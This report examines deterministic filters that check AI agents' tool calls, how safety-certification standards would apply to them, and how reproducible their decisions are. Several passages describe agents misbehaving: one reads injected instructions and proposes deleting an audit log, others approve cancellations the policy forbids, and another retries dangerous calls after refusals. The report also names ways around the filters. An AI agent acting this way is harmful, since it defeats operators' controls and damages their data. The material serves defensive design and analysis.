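# Rule-based guardrails on AI agents and the accuracy requirements of safety certification

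## AI agents, rule-based filters and the argument for certifying them

A rule-based filter for an AI agent is a computer program that allows or blocks each action the agent proposes, before the action takes effect. The agent runs on a language model, whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. The filter applies fixed rules and is deterministic, meaning that the same input should always produce the same decision. Some vendors and researchers therefore hope that engineers could certify the filter in a similar way to aircraft software, and that a certified filter would do much to make the agent comply with the law. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, for example, obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to reach and declare a suitable level of accuracy.

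### Agents and tool calls

An agent here is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. The model itself only produces text. A surrounding program gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a set of parameters. The model can respond with a tool call, which is a structured request to run one of those tools with particular arguments. The program runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next message or call. Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, a post from April 2026, traces this path for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. It reports that the protocol has no built-in checkpoint between the model's choice of a tool and the execution of the call to decide whether that agent may make that call with those arguments.

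An airline's customer-service agent makes the problem concrete. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, published a test environment in which an agent serves simulated customers. The airline part has a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, with six tools that read it and six that change it. One of the six that change it is `cancel_reservation`. The airline's written policy lets the agent cancel only if the customer has flown no part of the trip and at least one of these conditions holds:

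- the customer made the booking within the last 24 hours;
- the airline cancelled the flight;
- it is a business-class flight;
- the customer has travel insurance and the insurance covers the reason for cancelling.

Elsewhere the policy limits the insurance to health or weather reasons. If the customer has already flown any segment, the agent must transfer the case to a human. As a logical formula, the rule is:

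$$\text{allow} = \neg F \wedge \big(H \vee C \vee B \vee (I \wedge R)\big)$$

F means that the customer has flown some part of the trip, H that the booking is less than 24 hours old, C that the airline cancelled, B that the flight is business class, I that the customer has insurance, and R that the insurance covers the reason.

Suppose a customer booked an insured economy ticket 29 hours ago and wants to cancel because her plans have changed. I is true and H, C, B and R are false, so the rule forbids the cancellation. If she is ill instead, R becomes true and the rule permits it. The agent has to ask her for the reason, because the policy's list of what a reservation record contains includes the time of booking and the insurance but not a reason for cancelling.

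The cancellation tool enforces none of this. According to the policy, "The API does not check that cancellation rules are met", so compliance depends on the agent. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, call such tools policy-permissive. A tool of this kind may confirm that a reservation exists and then mark it as cancelled even if the policy forbids it. When they ran the airline tasks with GPT-4o mini, a small and by now old model, 78% of the failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool raising an error that would have alerted an operator.

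### Where the filter sits

A filter goes into the gap between the proposed call and its execution. Reddy and colleagues (who call it a gate; others say guardrail or policy check) define it as a function of three inputs:

$$g(\text{tool name}, \text{arguments}, \text{database state}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow}, \text{reject}\}$$

When the agent proposes to cancel a reservation, the filter looks up the record and evaluates the rule. If the rule is satisfied, the original call runs unchanged. If not, the filter blocks the call and sends the agent a structured message with the reason, which the agent can use to try another plan. The filter does not write to the database or call a model.

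Engineers can write the rules directly in code, as Reddy and colleagues did in Python. They can also keep the rules in a separate file and have a policy engine, a general program that reads such files, apply them to every call. Microsoft's toolkit uses a policy engine. With either approach, the designer has to choose what happens when the filter crashes. A fail-open filter lets the call through, while a fail-closed filter blocks it. Reddy and colleagues chose fail-open to avoid accidentally blocking legitimate calls.

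A more general-purpose example is Aegis, which Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe as a firewall for tool calls. It handles database queries, shell commands and file access rather than airline bookings. Their motivating case is an agent that should summarise customer feedback, but reads feedback containing hidden instructions and then proposes a database query that also deletes the audit log. Aegis suspends the call and runs it through three stages:

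1. It extracts every piece of text from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and treats a call as suspicious if it has to stop short.
2. It compares the text with 22 patterns of known attacks in seven categories.
3. It checks the call against the operator's own policies.

Aegis allows each call, blocks it, or holds it until a human reviewer decides. Yuan and colleagues tested it on a suite of 48 attacks that they had assembled themselves, and it stopped all of them. It also stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls, all legitimate database queries containing an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may miss new kinds of attack and that Aegis has no defence against calls made outside the software it monitors.

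### Instructions and judges

A simpler alternative to a filter is to put the rules in the model's prompt. By default, τ²-bench gives the agent the whole airline policy this way, with an instruction always to follow it. When the agent breaks a rule, that rule is therefore usually in its prompt. Microsoft tried 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, on a setup that relied on prompt instructions alone, and measured a violation rate of 26.67%. This was an internal test by a company introducing its own filter, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the weakness is real. In one of the airline tasks, the customer gives a false booking time to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. A model with the correct rule in its prompt can still approve the cancellation if it accepts the false time. A filter avoids this error if it reads the booking time from the database.

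Another option is a judge, meaning a second language model that reviews each proposed call. Unlike a fixed rule, a judge can consider whether "my father is in hospital" counts as a health reason. But it is unpredictable in the same way as the first model, and a customer's story might mislead both. It is also slower. *NOMOS* (2026), which presents a way of compiling written policies into filters, compared a judge with a compiled filter. The judge needed 347 model calls over 250 simulations, one for each decision that would have changed the database. The compiled filter needed none and took about 3 microseconds per decision.

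Language models may still help write the rules that these filters apply. The NOMOS compiler uses 40 model calls to extract rules from a policy, and Aegis offers a model that turns plain-language descriptions into rules. In both cases, the check that runs on each call the agent makes is deterministic.

### What it means for a filter to be wrong

In software engineering, verification means showing that software does what its requirements say, and validation means showing that the requirements are right and that none is missing. A filter for the airline rule could pass verification even if its requirements were wrong. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) contains a reworded version of the cancellation policy that omits the need for a covered reason, so an economy passenger qualifies simply by having bought insurance. A filter built from that wording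 could do exactly what it says and still let every insured customer cancel over a change of plans. Even the original wording is ambiguous. Cao (2026) points out in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* that "business flight" could mean a flight booked in business class or one that the customer has upgraded since. A programmer has to pick a reading, and tests based on that reading will pass even if it is the wrong one. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which presents its own filter, states that deterministic rules are not necessarily correct, and that having a set of executable rules does not prove the policy is complete.

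A filter can also err in two directions. A false block stops a call that the policy permits, such as the sick customer's insured cancellation. A missed violation lets through a call that the policy forbids. One short rule can produce both. Yuan and colleagues print a sample policy that blocks database queries containing words such as UPDATE or DROP in capital letters. Taken alone, that rule would stop a harmless query on a column named LAST_UPDATE, and it would pass a deletion typed in lower case, since database languages generally ignore case and the pattern as printed does not. (The earlier scanning stage might well catch the deletion.)

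The usual measure of false blocks is precision, the share of blocked calls that should have been blocked, which depends heavily on how common violations are. Aegis wrongly stopped 1.2% of harmless calls. If one call in a thousand were an attack and Aegis caught every one, it would stop about twelve harmless calls for each attack, a precision of around 8%. In its own test sets, where attacks were far more common, the same behaviour gives a precision of 48 out of 54, or 89%. Precision also doesn't account for missed violations, because they are never among the blocked calls. Reddy and colleagues found that precision varied widely even among filters they had written for the same airline, so they recommend auditing each filter separately.

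### The argument for certification

With these terms in place, the case for certifying a filter and relying on it to satisfy the law runs as follows:

1. The same call always gets the same decision.
2. Engineers can test the filter to full structural coverage, so that tests derived from its requirements exercise all of the code's structure.
3. The filter's rules state everything that it must prevent.
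4. A filter tested in this way makes no errors.
5. Every action the agent takes passes through the filter, and blocking an action is safe.
6. The agent therefore meets its accuracy duty.

This is a reconstruction. Vendors and researchers make these claims piecemeal, often with qualifications that disappear once the pieces are put together.

The first premise is the most common. Data443, a security vendor, promises almost word for word that identical input produces an identical decision. The second comes from aviation, where NASA engineers describe one form of structural coverage as stringent but achievable. V-Model Extension Pack's *DO-178C Traceability*, a developer's blog post about documentation tools for aircraft software, gives the underlying reasoning, which is that engineers can write unit tests for a deterministic script but not for a language model's judgement. The post applies this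 reasoning only to documentation tools, though extending it to agent filters is a natural step.

Premise 3 is usually left implicit, as in *What Are AI Agent Guardrails*, where the vendor SupraWall claims that deterministic enforcement is 100% resistant to injected instructions. A rule that forbids a particular database command may stop that command every time, but the 100% figure holds for all attacks only if someone has written a rule for each of them.

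In support of premise 4, AgenticRail's *913,079 ALLOW. Zero denials* (2026) reports zero errors across 913,079 decisions and attributes this to determinism. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) states a more careful version as a theorem: if the check is deterministic, correctly implemented and applied to every action, then no output from the model can cause an action that the check denies. This is true, but it nearly restates its own conditions. It leaves open whether the check denies the right things, which is premise 3, and it assumes the first half of premise 5.

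SupraWall asserts that first half, saying that its product intercepts every tool call. One reason to doubt it is that Yuan and colleagues exclude calls made outside the software they monitor. Another is that Microsoft admits its toolkit does not yet detect harmful sequences of calls that are each permissible alone. As for the second half, whether blocking is safe depends on what the agent was trying to do, because a refusal can leave a customer stranded.

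The last step in the argument, premise 6, is the largest inference. AgenticRail claims in *Deterministic vs Probabilistic AI Agents* that two governance frameworks, the US NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, require deterministic enforcement as evidence of control. SupraWall labels its approach compliant with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, but that article concerns human oversight, and the duty of accuracy is in Article 15. Premise 6 therefore goes further than either claim.

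The premises also concern different things. The first two are about the filter's code, and the third is about its rules. The fourth depends on both, because without premise 3 it would mean only that the filter applies its written rules without error. The fifth is about the system around the filter, and the sixth is about the agent, whose accuracy none of the earlier premises establishes. A reader could accept the first two and reject the rest, so the premises are examined separately, starting with the certification standards behind premise 2, which require more rigour for software whose failure could cause more harm.

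## What certification standards demand of software

A certification standard for software lists the work developers must do and the evidence they must keep before an authority will accept their program in a system that could hurt people. DO-178C is the standard for software on board civil aircraft. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems across industry, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. All three require more work where a failure would do more harm. None of them sets a maximum error rate for software, so a certificate doesn't prove that a program is accurate.

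DO-178C dates from 2011 and is still the current version, according to *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*, a page by RTCA, the American standards body that publishes it. Its stated purpose, according to *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), is to help developers produce software that does its job, with enough confidence in its safety to meet the airworthiness rules. This purpose does not specify what share of the software's decisions must be correct.

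### From hazard to assurance level

The process starts with the aircraft rather than the software. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and publishes advisory circulars describing acceptable ways to comply with its regulations. One of them, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), calls for a functional hazard assessment early in the design. Engineers consider what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped working or worked wrongly, then sort the resulting failure conditions into five classes by severity. The class limits how often the condition may occur and sets the assurance level of any software that could cause it.

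| Failure condition | Typical effect on people | Permitted frequency per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives (needing independence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 (30) |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the crew | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 (18) |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 (5) |
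| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less | D | 26 (2) |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |

The class depends on what a failure would do, not on whether the law requires the equipment. A transponder is required, yet the FAA notes that its failure may have only minor effects, while an autopilot is optional but could cause a catastrophe if it failed. Engineers may take some account of people who would notice and correct a failure, but the FAA warns against relying on the crew in place of proper design.

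Protective systems go through the same assessment. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives the example of an automatic system that detects and suppresses fires in the cargo hold. The system reduces the fire hazard, but engineers then have to consider how it could fail and what new hazards it could introduce. A filter on an agent raises similar concerns, because it could miss a violation or block something that people urgently need.

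### Objectives and evidence

Once the software has a level, DO-178C lists the objectives for that level, activities that would achieve them, and the evidence that would show they were met. The objectives cover planning, requirements, design, code, testing, control of changes and quality assurance. For some objectives, the person who checks the work can't be the person who produced it, which is the independence counted in the table. The number of objectives increases most from Level D to Level C. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but twelve more that need independence.

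To certify the airline cancellation filter at the stricter levels, a team would start with a high-level requirement, for example that the filter must block a cancellation if the customer has flown any segment. Below that, it would write low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, such as which field of the reservation record shows a flown segment and what the filter should do if that field is empty. Reviewers would check each layer against the one above.

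The team would also keep a trace in both directions, so that an auditor could get from any line of code to the requirement behind it, or from a requirement to its tests. Testers would derive the tests from the requirements. Some tests would use normal inputs, such as a booking 23 hours old, and others would check robustness with inputs such as a booking time in the future. The testers would then measure how much of the code's structure the tests had exercised, with a demanding metric called MC/DC at Level A.

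Keeping the rules in a separate policy file wouldn't avoid this work. DO-178C would treat the file as a parameter data item, meaning a file that changes a program's behaviour without changing its code. Developers have to verify such a file together with the program or test the program over every value the file could contain. It is hard to imagine testing every value for a policy engine, which is designed to accept whatever rules people write. So the team would probably have to certify the engine with one particular set of rules.

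Later edits would also require more work. When a company modifies software that the FAA approved under an earlier version of the standard, the FAA expects it to analyse the impact of the change and repeat any verification that the analysis shows is needed. This process would be slow for an airline that revised its refund policy every month.

### Acceptance by the authority

DO-178C is an industry document that has no legal force by itself but matters because regulators recognise it. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), usually known as AC 20-115D, calls it "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying with the rules on aircraft software. (ED-12C is the European name for the same text.) The circular isn't mandatory either, but a company that chooses this route has to follow it in all applicable respects. The company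 has to satisfy every objective for its software's level, submit certain documents and let the FAA see the rest on request.

A company can propose an alternative method. In Europe, under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), the alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety, and the agency must approve it for the particular product. This is hard to do. Rushby points out that under the previous version, DO-178B, an applicant could replace one of the methods by showing that the new one met the same intent, but the standard mostly didn't state the intent. Partly in response to this kind of gap, Holloway and Graydon reconstructed, level by level, the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. They observed that the argument ultimately relies on a separate safety process and on the system requirements that developers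 receive.

Aviation authorities don't certify software by itself, which is a more basic difficulty for a vendor with a stand-alone filter. According to Rushby, the FAA certifies only complete aircraft or engines, because experience has shown that many dangerous situations come from unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems. Suppliers of some reusable components can carry their evidence from one project to the next, but the approval still applies to the aircraft. The less restrictive IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 let a supplier develop a component against assumed requirements, but whoever builds the final system has to show that those assumptions hold. In either case, calling a filter "certified" is incomplete without the standard, the level and the system (or the assumptions about it).

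### Why software has no permitted error rate

The table above might suggest that Level A software may fail once in a billion hours. That is a common misreading. The figure of 10⁻⁹ belongs to the failure condition, such as losing control of the aircraft, which could have many causes. Rushby gives one derivation of it. Take 100 aircraft of a type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, with ten systems on board that each have ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. If nobody should expect any of these conditions to occur in the life of the whole fleet, each one can have a probability per hour of about:

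$$\frac{1}{(100 \times 3000 \times 33) \times (10 \times 10)} \approx \frac{1}{10^{7} \times 10^{2}} = 10^{-9}$$

Engineers can work towards such a figure for hardware because hardware failures are largely random. Relays of the same type wear out at different times, so a manufacturer can estimate their failure rate from a large sample. Adding a second relay helps because the two will probably not fail at the same moment.

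Software doesn't wear out. Its faults are systematic, meaning they come from a mistake in the requirements, design or code and produce the same failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. If the cancellation filter compares a booking time in Greenwich time with a clock set to New York time, it will apply the 24-hour limit incorrectly to every booking within a few hours of that limit, on every server, until somebody corrects the code. A second copy of the filter would fail on the same bookings. The FAA counts failures with a common cause as a single failure and doesn't allow a single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable it is.

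The faulty filter's error rate can be measured, but it depends on how many customers cancel close to the limit. A deterministic filter is either always right or always wrong for a given call, record and clock reading, so an error rate of 1 in 1,000 describes both the filter and its traffic. An attacker who found the fault could make the filter fail every time.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), which the 2024 circular replaced, said that its methods didn't directly apply to software because "it is not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" that might remain after testing. The 2024 circular defines errors separately from failures and handles errors through development assurance, the planned work of finding and correcting mistakes, with more rigour where the harm could be greater. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, likewise says in its *Introduction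 to DO-178C* (2022) that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors. DO-178C mentions software reliability models, which try to estimate such a rate, but lists them as alternative methods, according to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014).

This leaves a puzzle, which Rushby calls a conundrum. The aircraft-level targets are probabilities, while the software objectives are all about correctness. Why should more evidence of correctness make software suitable for a job with a lower permitted failure rate? His answer, which builds on earlier work by other researchers, uses the probability that the software is perfect. "Perfect" here means that it would never cause a safety failure, judged against the requirements as they should have been. In simplified form:

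$$P(\text{failure}) \leq P(\text{imperfect}) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{imperfect})$$

Regulators in different industries treat the two factors differently. Nuclear regulators assume that the software in protection systems is imperfect, which sets the first factor to 1, and require enough random testing to show that the second is below a limit, typically 1 in 1,000 demands. Software reliability can therefore be quantified. Aircraft regulators instead assume that imperfect software will fail, so everything depends on the first factor, which the DO-178 objectives are meant to make small.

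Rushby doubts that Level A of DO-178B makes the probability of imperfection as small as 10⁻⁹. From the incidents on record, he guesses that recent aircraft software fails about once in 10⁷ hours, or more often. If testing of the whole aircraft accounts for a factor of 10⁻³, Level A would deliver a probability of only about 10⁻⁴. These are rough guesses, and he says he is cutting corners, but they show that the certificate is far from being a measured error rate.

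Essentially all the flight software failures he knew of came from bad requirements, and none from programming errors. He also wrote that nobody had yet blamed a crash in passenger service on software. In the two later Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, software acting on a faulty sensor reading repeatedly pushed the nose down, largely as its designers had specified. If the pattern holds for agent filters, the DO-178C process would help most with the filter's code, but failures would more likely come from its rules.

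### IEC 61508 and ISO 26262

IEC 61508 makes the numerical targets more prominent, so it is easier to misread. It covers safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank is too high. Each function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4 based on how much it must reduce the risk. If the plant needs the function no more than once a year, the target is a probability of dangerous failure each time. If the plant needs it more often or continuously, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

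| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

These bands apply to the whole function, from the pressure sensor through the computer to the valve. Engineers calculate the contribution of random hardware failures and check that the total fits the band. For software, developers usually use the methods that the standard recommends for that SIL, with stronger recommendations at higher levels. A program "suitable for SIL 3" has therefore normally been through a SIL 3 development process, which does not require anyone to have observed it failing less than once in 1,000 demands.

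ISO 26262 works similarly but grades hazards differently. Engineers score how severe the injuries could be, how often drivers are in a situation where the failure would matter, and how easily they could keep control. Together the scores determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, or "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough. A steering failure would get ASIL D if it could kill someone in everyday driving and few drivers could correct it. Here too, the standard sets numerical targets for random hardware failures (below 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D) and lists methods for software.

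### What level a filter would get

None of these standards applies to an airline's booking system, but its cancellation filter can be classified as if they did. If the filter misses a violation, the airline loses some money, and if it wrongly blocks a cancellation, a customer loses money or has to phone the airline. Neither error injures anyone, so the filter would be Level E, for which DO-178C sets no objectives. It would have no SIL, and the automotive equivalent would be QM. The airline could still choose to follow the Level A process and might get a better filter, but its reasons would be commercial.

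A similar filter in a hospital could check drug orders drafted by an agent and block any dose above a maximum. The code could be almost identical, since it also compares a number with a limit, but a missed violation could let through ten times the intended dose of an opioid and kill the patient. On the aviation scale, a single death among people other than the crew is hazardous rather than catastrophic, which would mean Level B. Medical software has its own standard, IEC 62304, whose strictest class covers software that could contribute to death or serious injury. A pharmacist who reviews every order might justify a lower level, though probably not if the pharmacist has come to rely on the filter. False blocks also matter here, because the filter could delay an antidote.

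For an industrial valve, the required level depends heavily on what other protection exists. Suppose an agent helps to run a chemical plant and about once a year proposes opening a valve that would overfill a tank and burst it. The operator is willing to accept a burst once in 20,000 years, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year. If the tank has an independent relief valve that fails 1 time in 100, the filter can fail on at most this share of demands:

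$$\frac{5 \times 10^{-5}}{1 \times 10^{-2}} = 5 \times 10^{-3}$$

That is in the SIL 2 band. Without the relief valve, the limit would be 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is SIL 4, and most engineers would add another barrier rather than try to meet that limit.

The "once a year" figure is the weak part of this calculation because nobody can reliably predict how often the agent will do this. An agent that retries after each refusal, or that follows an attacker's instructions, might propose dangerous calls hundreds of times a day.

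In all three cases the filter is deterministic and the code is simple, but the required level ranges from none to the highest because it depends on the harm a failure could cause. Determinism helps developers meet the objectives, and a learned model would struggle to meet many of them, but determinism does not affect which objectives apply.

### What meeting an accuracy requirement could mean

Under these standards, certifying a filter most defensibly means that its developers wrote down what it must decide and met every objective for the level assigned to it based on the harm it could cause. A hospital with such evidence for its dose filter could say that the developers had followed a disciplined process to look for mistakes and had corrected those they found. It couldn't say that the filter was 99.9% accurate, because the process doesn't produce an accuracy figure.

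Authorities can approve software with known problems if the company justifies them, so certification wouldn't even show that the filter had no known faults. DO-178C includes a process for reporting and tracking problems, and the FAA has separate guidance on managing reports that are still open. Accuracy testing gives Aegis, the firewall for tool calls, a false-block rate of 1.2%. A certification engineer would instead record those blocks as one problem with a known cause, a pattern that mistakes ordinary "or" conditions for attacks, and would want the developers either to fix the pattern or to explain why leaving it was safe.

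A team could also write a numerical limit into the requirements, for example that the filter may block no more than 1 in 1,000 permitted drug orders. DO-178C doesn't rule this out, and the testers would have to verify the limit like any other requirement. But the standard doesn't supply a figure, so it would have to come from the hospital, a contract or a regulator. The testers would also need a sample of orders that resembled what the agent proposes, and they would have to measure again if the hospital replaced the agent with one that behaved differently.

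## Reproducibility: the same decision for the same call

The first premise of the argument for certification is that the filter's code always gives the same call the same decision. Taken literally, this is false, because two calls with the same tool name and arguments can deserve opposite decisions. Engineers can make it true only by treating everything else that affects the decision as part of the input.

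### The full input

A filter is reproducible if identical inputs always produce the same decision and nothing outside those inputs can affect it. Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, turn this into a requirement that a program can pass or fail. It is part of a conformance profile, a list of properties that a system must have at the point where an agent's high-risk action gets permission to run. If B is everything the filter reads, d its decision and r its main reason, then:

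$$B_1 \equiv B_2 \implies d_1 = d_2 \wedge r_1 = r_2$$

The sign ≡ means that the two inputs are the same once converted to a standard form, so the order of fields in a message doesn't matter. The profile also requires the decision to depend on B alone, so the filter may use a result from a clock, network service, random number generator or language model only if B already contains it.

For the airline's cancellation filter, B has seven parts:

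| Input | In the cancellation example | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | `cancel_reservation` | A developer renames the tool or alters what it does |
| Arguments | The reservation number, and the customer's reason if the agent passes it on | The agent words the reason differently |
| Database state | Booking time, cabin, insurance, segments flown | The customer boards the plane |
| Clock | The time of the request | Time passes |
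| Session history | Cancellations the agent has already made | The agent makes another one |
| Rule version | A 24-hour limit | The airline revises its policy |
| Engine version | The program and libraries that evaluate the rule | Someone installs an update |

Reddy and colleagues' definition of a filter lists only the first three, so the clock would have to count as part of the database state. Only some rules depend on session history. In AWS's service for controlling agents, ordinary policies depend only on the current request, while *Temporal policies* also use a record of earlier events in the session. Their conditions can include how many times something has happened within a period (InfoQ, 2026). An airline could use one to stop an agent after five cancellations in an hour, so the same call would pass as the fifth cancellation but fail as the sixth.

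### A minute either side of the limit

Suppose a customer books an uninsured economy ticket at 10:00 on Monday. She has flown no part of the trip and the airline hasn't cancelled it, so the decision to allow a cancellation depends only on whether the booking is less than 24 hours old. The filter correctly allows the agent's cancellation call at 09:59 on Tuesday and correctly blocks the same call at 10:01.

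Both are also reproducible if the log contains the time. An auditor who reruns the first call a month later, with the clock input set to 09:59 on that Tuesday, will get "allow" again. Without the recorded time, the rerun would use the current date and return "block", and the original, correct decision would look like a missed violation.

The format of the time matters too. *Insuring Every Action* (2026), which proposes a framework for insuring what agents do, bars its policy check from reading the system clock and fixes the time zone and precision in advance. A log that rounded to the nearest hour would show both of the customer's requests as 24 hours old. Time zones can cause subtler errors. Suppose a New Yorker books at 10:00 on the Saturday before the clocks go forward and cancels at 10:30 on Sunday. A filter that subtracts one local time from the other gets 24½ hours and blocks the call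 on every run, although only 23½ hours have passed.

Policy engines differ in how they get the time. Cedar, the policy language that AWS's service builds on, has no function for the current time, according to its *datetime extension*, so the surrounding application has to supply it. Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source engine, has such a function. It returns the same value throughout one evaluation, according to the engine's documentation, but the next evaluation will get a new one.

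### What breaks repeatability

The simplest problem is a log that points to data instead of storing it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a pointer to the "current" state of a code repository is not enough for replay, because that state will have changed by the time anyone reviews it. A reservation number has the same weakness, because the record will show a cancelled booking when the auditor looks it up.

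Data can also change between the check and the action. The filter might approve a cancellation at 09:59:59, and the tool might run three seconds later, after the limit has passed. If the filter holds a call for a human reviewer, as Aegis sometimes does, the gap could last hours. Replaying the call will still reproduce the decision, because the log contains the filter's inputs, even though the airline's policy no longer permitted the action when it happened.

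Wu and colleagues deal with this by turning each approval into a single-use grant with an expiry time. Just before the action, the system checks that the call, the rule versions and the relevant data still match those it approved. The check, the use of the grant and the action must happen as one indivisible step, because acting separately would still leave a short gap after the check. In each of 100 trials of their prototype, 32 requests tried to use the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded. The prototype covers one kind of money transfer and keeps its grants in memory, and they don't present it as ready for production.

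Software updates are harder to notice. A new library version might parse a date differently, or a government might change its daylight-saving rules, which would alter what "New York time" means. *Insuring Every Action* makes version numbers part of the declared input, so an upgrade shows up as a different run. If the engine applies the first rule that matches, moving a rule while tidying the policy file could also turn a block into an allow. The filter in *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) avoids this with a fixed order of precedence, in which a matching prohibition always wins and a rule requiring human review overrides one that allows.

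Exceptions are the last common cause of inconsistent decisions. If the database doesn't respond in time, the filter has no record to evaluate, and the result depends on how the designer chose to handle failures. With Reddy and colleagues' fail-open design, the filter could block a forbidden cancellation when the database responds and allow it when the database times out. Unless someone logged the timeout, these would look like different decisions on the same input. Wu and colleagues' profile prohibits an "allow" when the evaluation is incomplete.

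Developers can test for hidden inputs. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system for replaying agent runs, which includes a strict mode for this purpose. Code that reads the system clock passes in permissive mode but fails in strict mode, which reports the event responsible.

### What the log must contain

To replay a decision, an auditor needs the values of all seven inputs, or references to stored copies that nobody can change. The log should also contain the decision, the reason and any error.

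Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* come fairly close to making decisions reproducible. Each entry can hold the input, the result, the time, the revision of the rules and the version of the engine. It can also hold the answers to lookups that might return something different next time, such as web requests made during the evaluation. But the engine drops these answers if the entry gets too large, and it drops whole entries if decisions arrive faster than a configured limit. Operators can also mask sensitive fields. Masking a password probably does no harm, but masking the booking time would make the 24-hour rule impossible to replay.

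A log can also make a system look more consistent than it was. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) measured how often agents repeated their decisions. When its test software could not find a valid decision in the model's answer, the software filled in a default, and the logs don't show which decisions were defaults. Two unreadable answers would therefore count as agreement. The software also rewrote the logs for the cases where decisions had varied and left the tool outputs empty, which ruled out a fuller replay.

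*Brain API* (2026) compares its own detailed decision record with the log of an ordinary admission check, using six questions an auditor might ask. All six could be answered from the detailed record, but only two from the ordinary log. The test also re-derived all 10 decisions from the detailed record alone. However, it relied on the record to identify which options had passed the policy, so it showed that the record was consistent, not that the engine had applied the policy correctly. Checking that would require the rules and the original inputs.

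The auditor also has to know that nobody has edited the log. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues link the entries with a hash, a short fingerprint of the data:

$$h_i = \text{SHA256}(h_{i-1} \parallel R_i)$$

R is the new entry. Each fingerprint also covers the one before it, so changing an old entry invalidates every later fingerprint. Someone with full control of the store could still recompute the whole chain, so the operator needs to keep a recent fingerprint somewhere else or sign the entries.

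### What reproducibility is good for

A reproducible filter makes rule changes much easier to test. If the airline wanted to shorten the limit from 24 hours to 12, it could replay last month's calls under the new rule without cancelling anything. *Faramesh* (2026) describes another control system for agents that supports this kind of replay. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend listing the calls that the new rules would newly allow, deny or send for review before the rules go live. With everything else fixed, each difference comes from the rule change. If the filter could give different decisions for the same call, the team would need many runs to separate the effect of the rule change from random variation.

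Investigating an incident requires the rules that were in force when it happened. Suppose the airline discovers an improper refund and replays the call with the rule version, data and time from the log. If the filter returns "allow" again, the fault is probably in the rules, the code or the data. If it returns "block", something missing from the log, perhaps a timeout, affected the original decision.

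Regulators care about this kind of checking, but they rarely require identical output. Suzuki (2026) reviewed their expectations in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, a study of models that check device documents against requirements. US rules on electronic records call for accuracy and "consistent intended performance". In 2026, papers from the US and Japanese medical regulators listed reproducibility across repeated runs among the properties to evaluate in generative AI devices. According to Suzuki, only a consultation draft of EU rules on medicine manufacturing specifically mentions identical outputs. That draft would cover only models with deterministic output and exclude language models from critical uses, though its drafters have since discussed allowing them depending on the risk. None of these documents is about agent filters, but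 the general requirement that someone else can check a recorded result would be reasonable for a filter too.

Suzuki also separates repeatability from reproducibility, following draft guidance from the US regulator. Repeatability means getting the same result under the same conditions, while reproducibility means getting it when specified conditions change, such as the day or the machine. A vendor who sends one call to a filter a thousand times in an afternoon has tested only repeatability.

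### Reproducible and wrong

Reproducibility makes a filter's errors easier to find and correct, but it doesn't indicate how many there are. A filter that allows every call is perfectly reproducible. A rule-based filter with 5% precision is also reproducible, but it wrongly stops nineteen calls for every one it stops correctly, and it repeats those errors on every rerun.

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) treats accuracy and reproducibility as separate requirements. Ahuja tested four language models, each in three set-ups, on six kinds of financial document work, and ran each case three times. A configuration passed the demonstration bar if it got one case right once. To pass the production bar, it needed at least 99% accuracy over all cases and repeats, identical output for identical input, real citations, and informative confidence scores. Of the 72 configurations, 57 passed the demonstration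 bar and 32 passed the production bar. Among the 25 that passed only the demonstration bar, 22 failed on accuracy and 8 on reproducibility, including 3 that failed on reproducibility alone.

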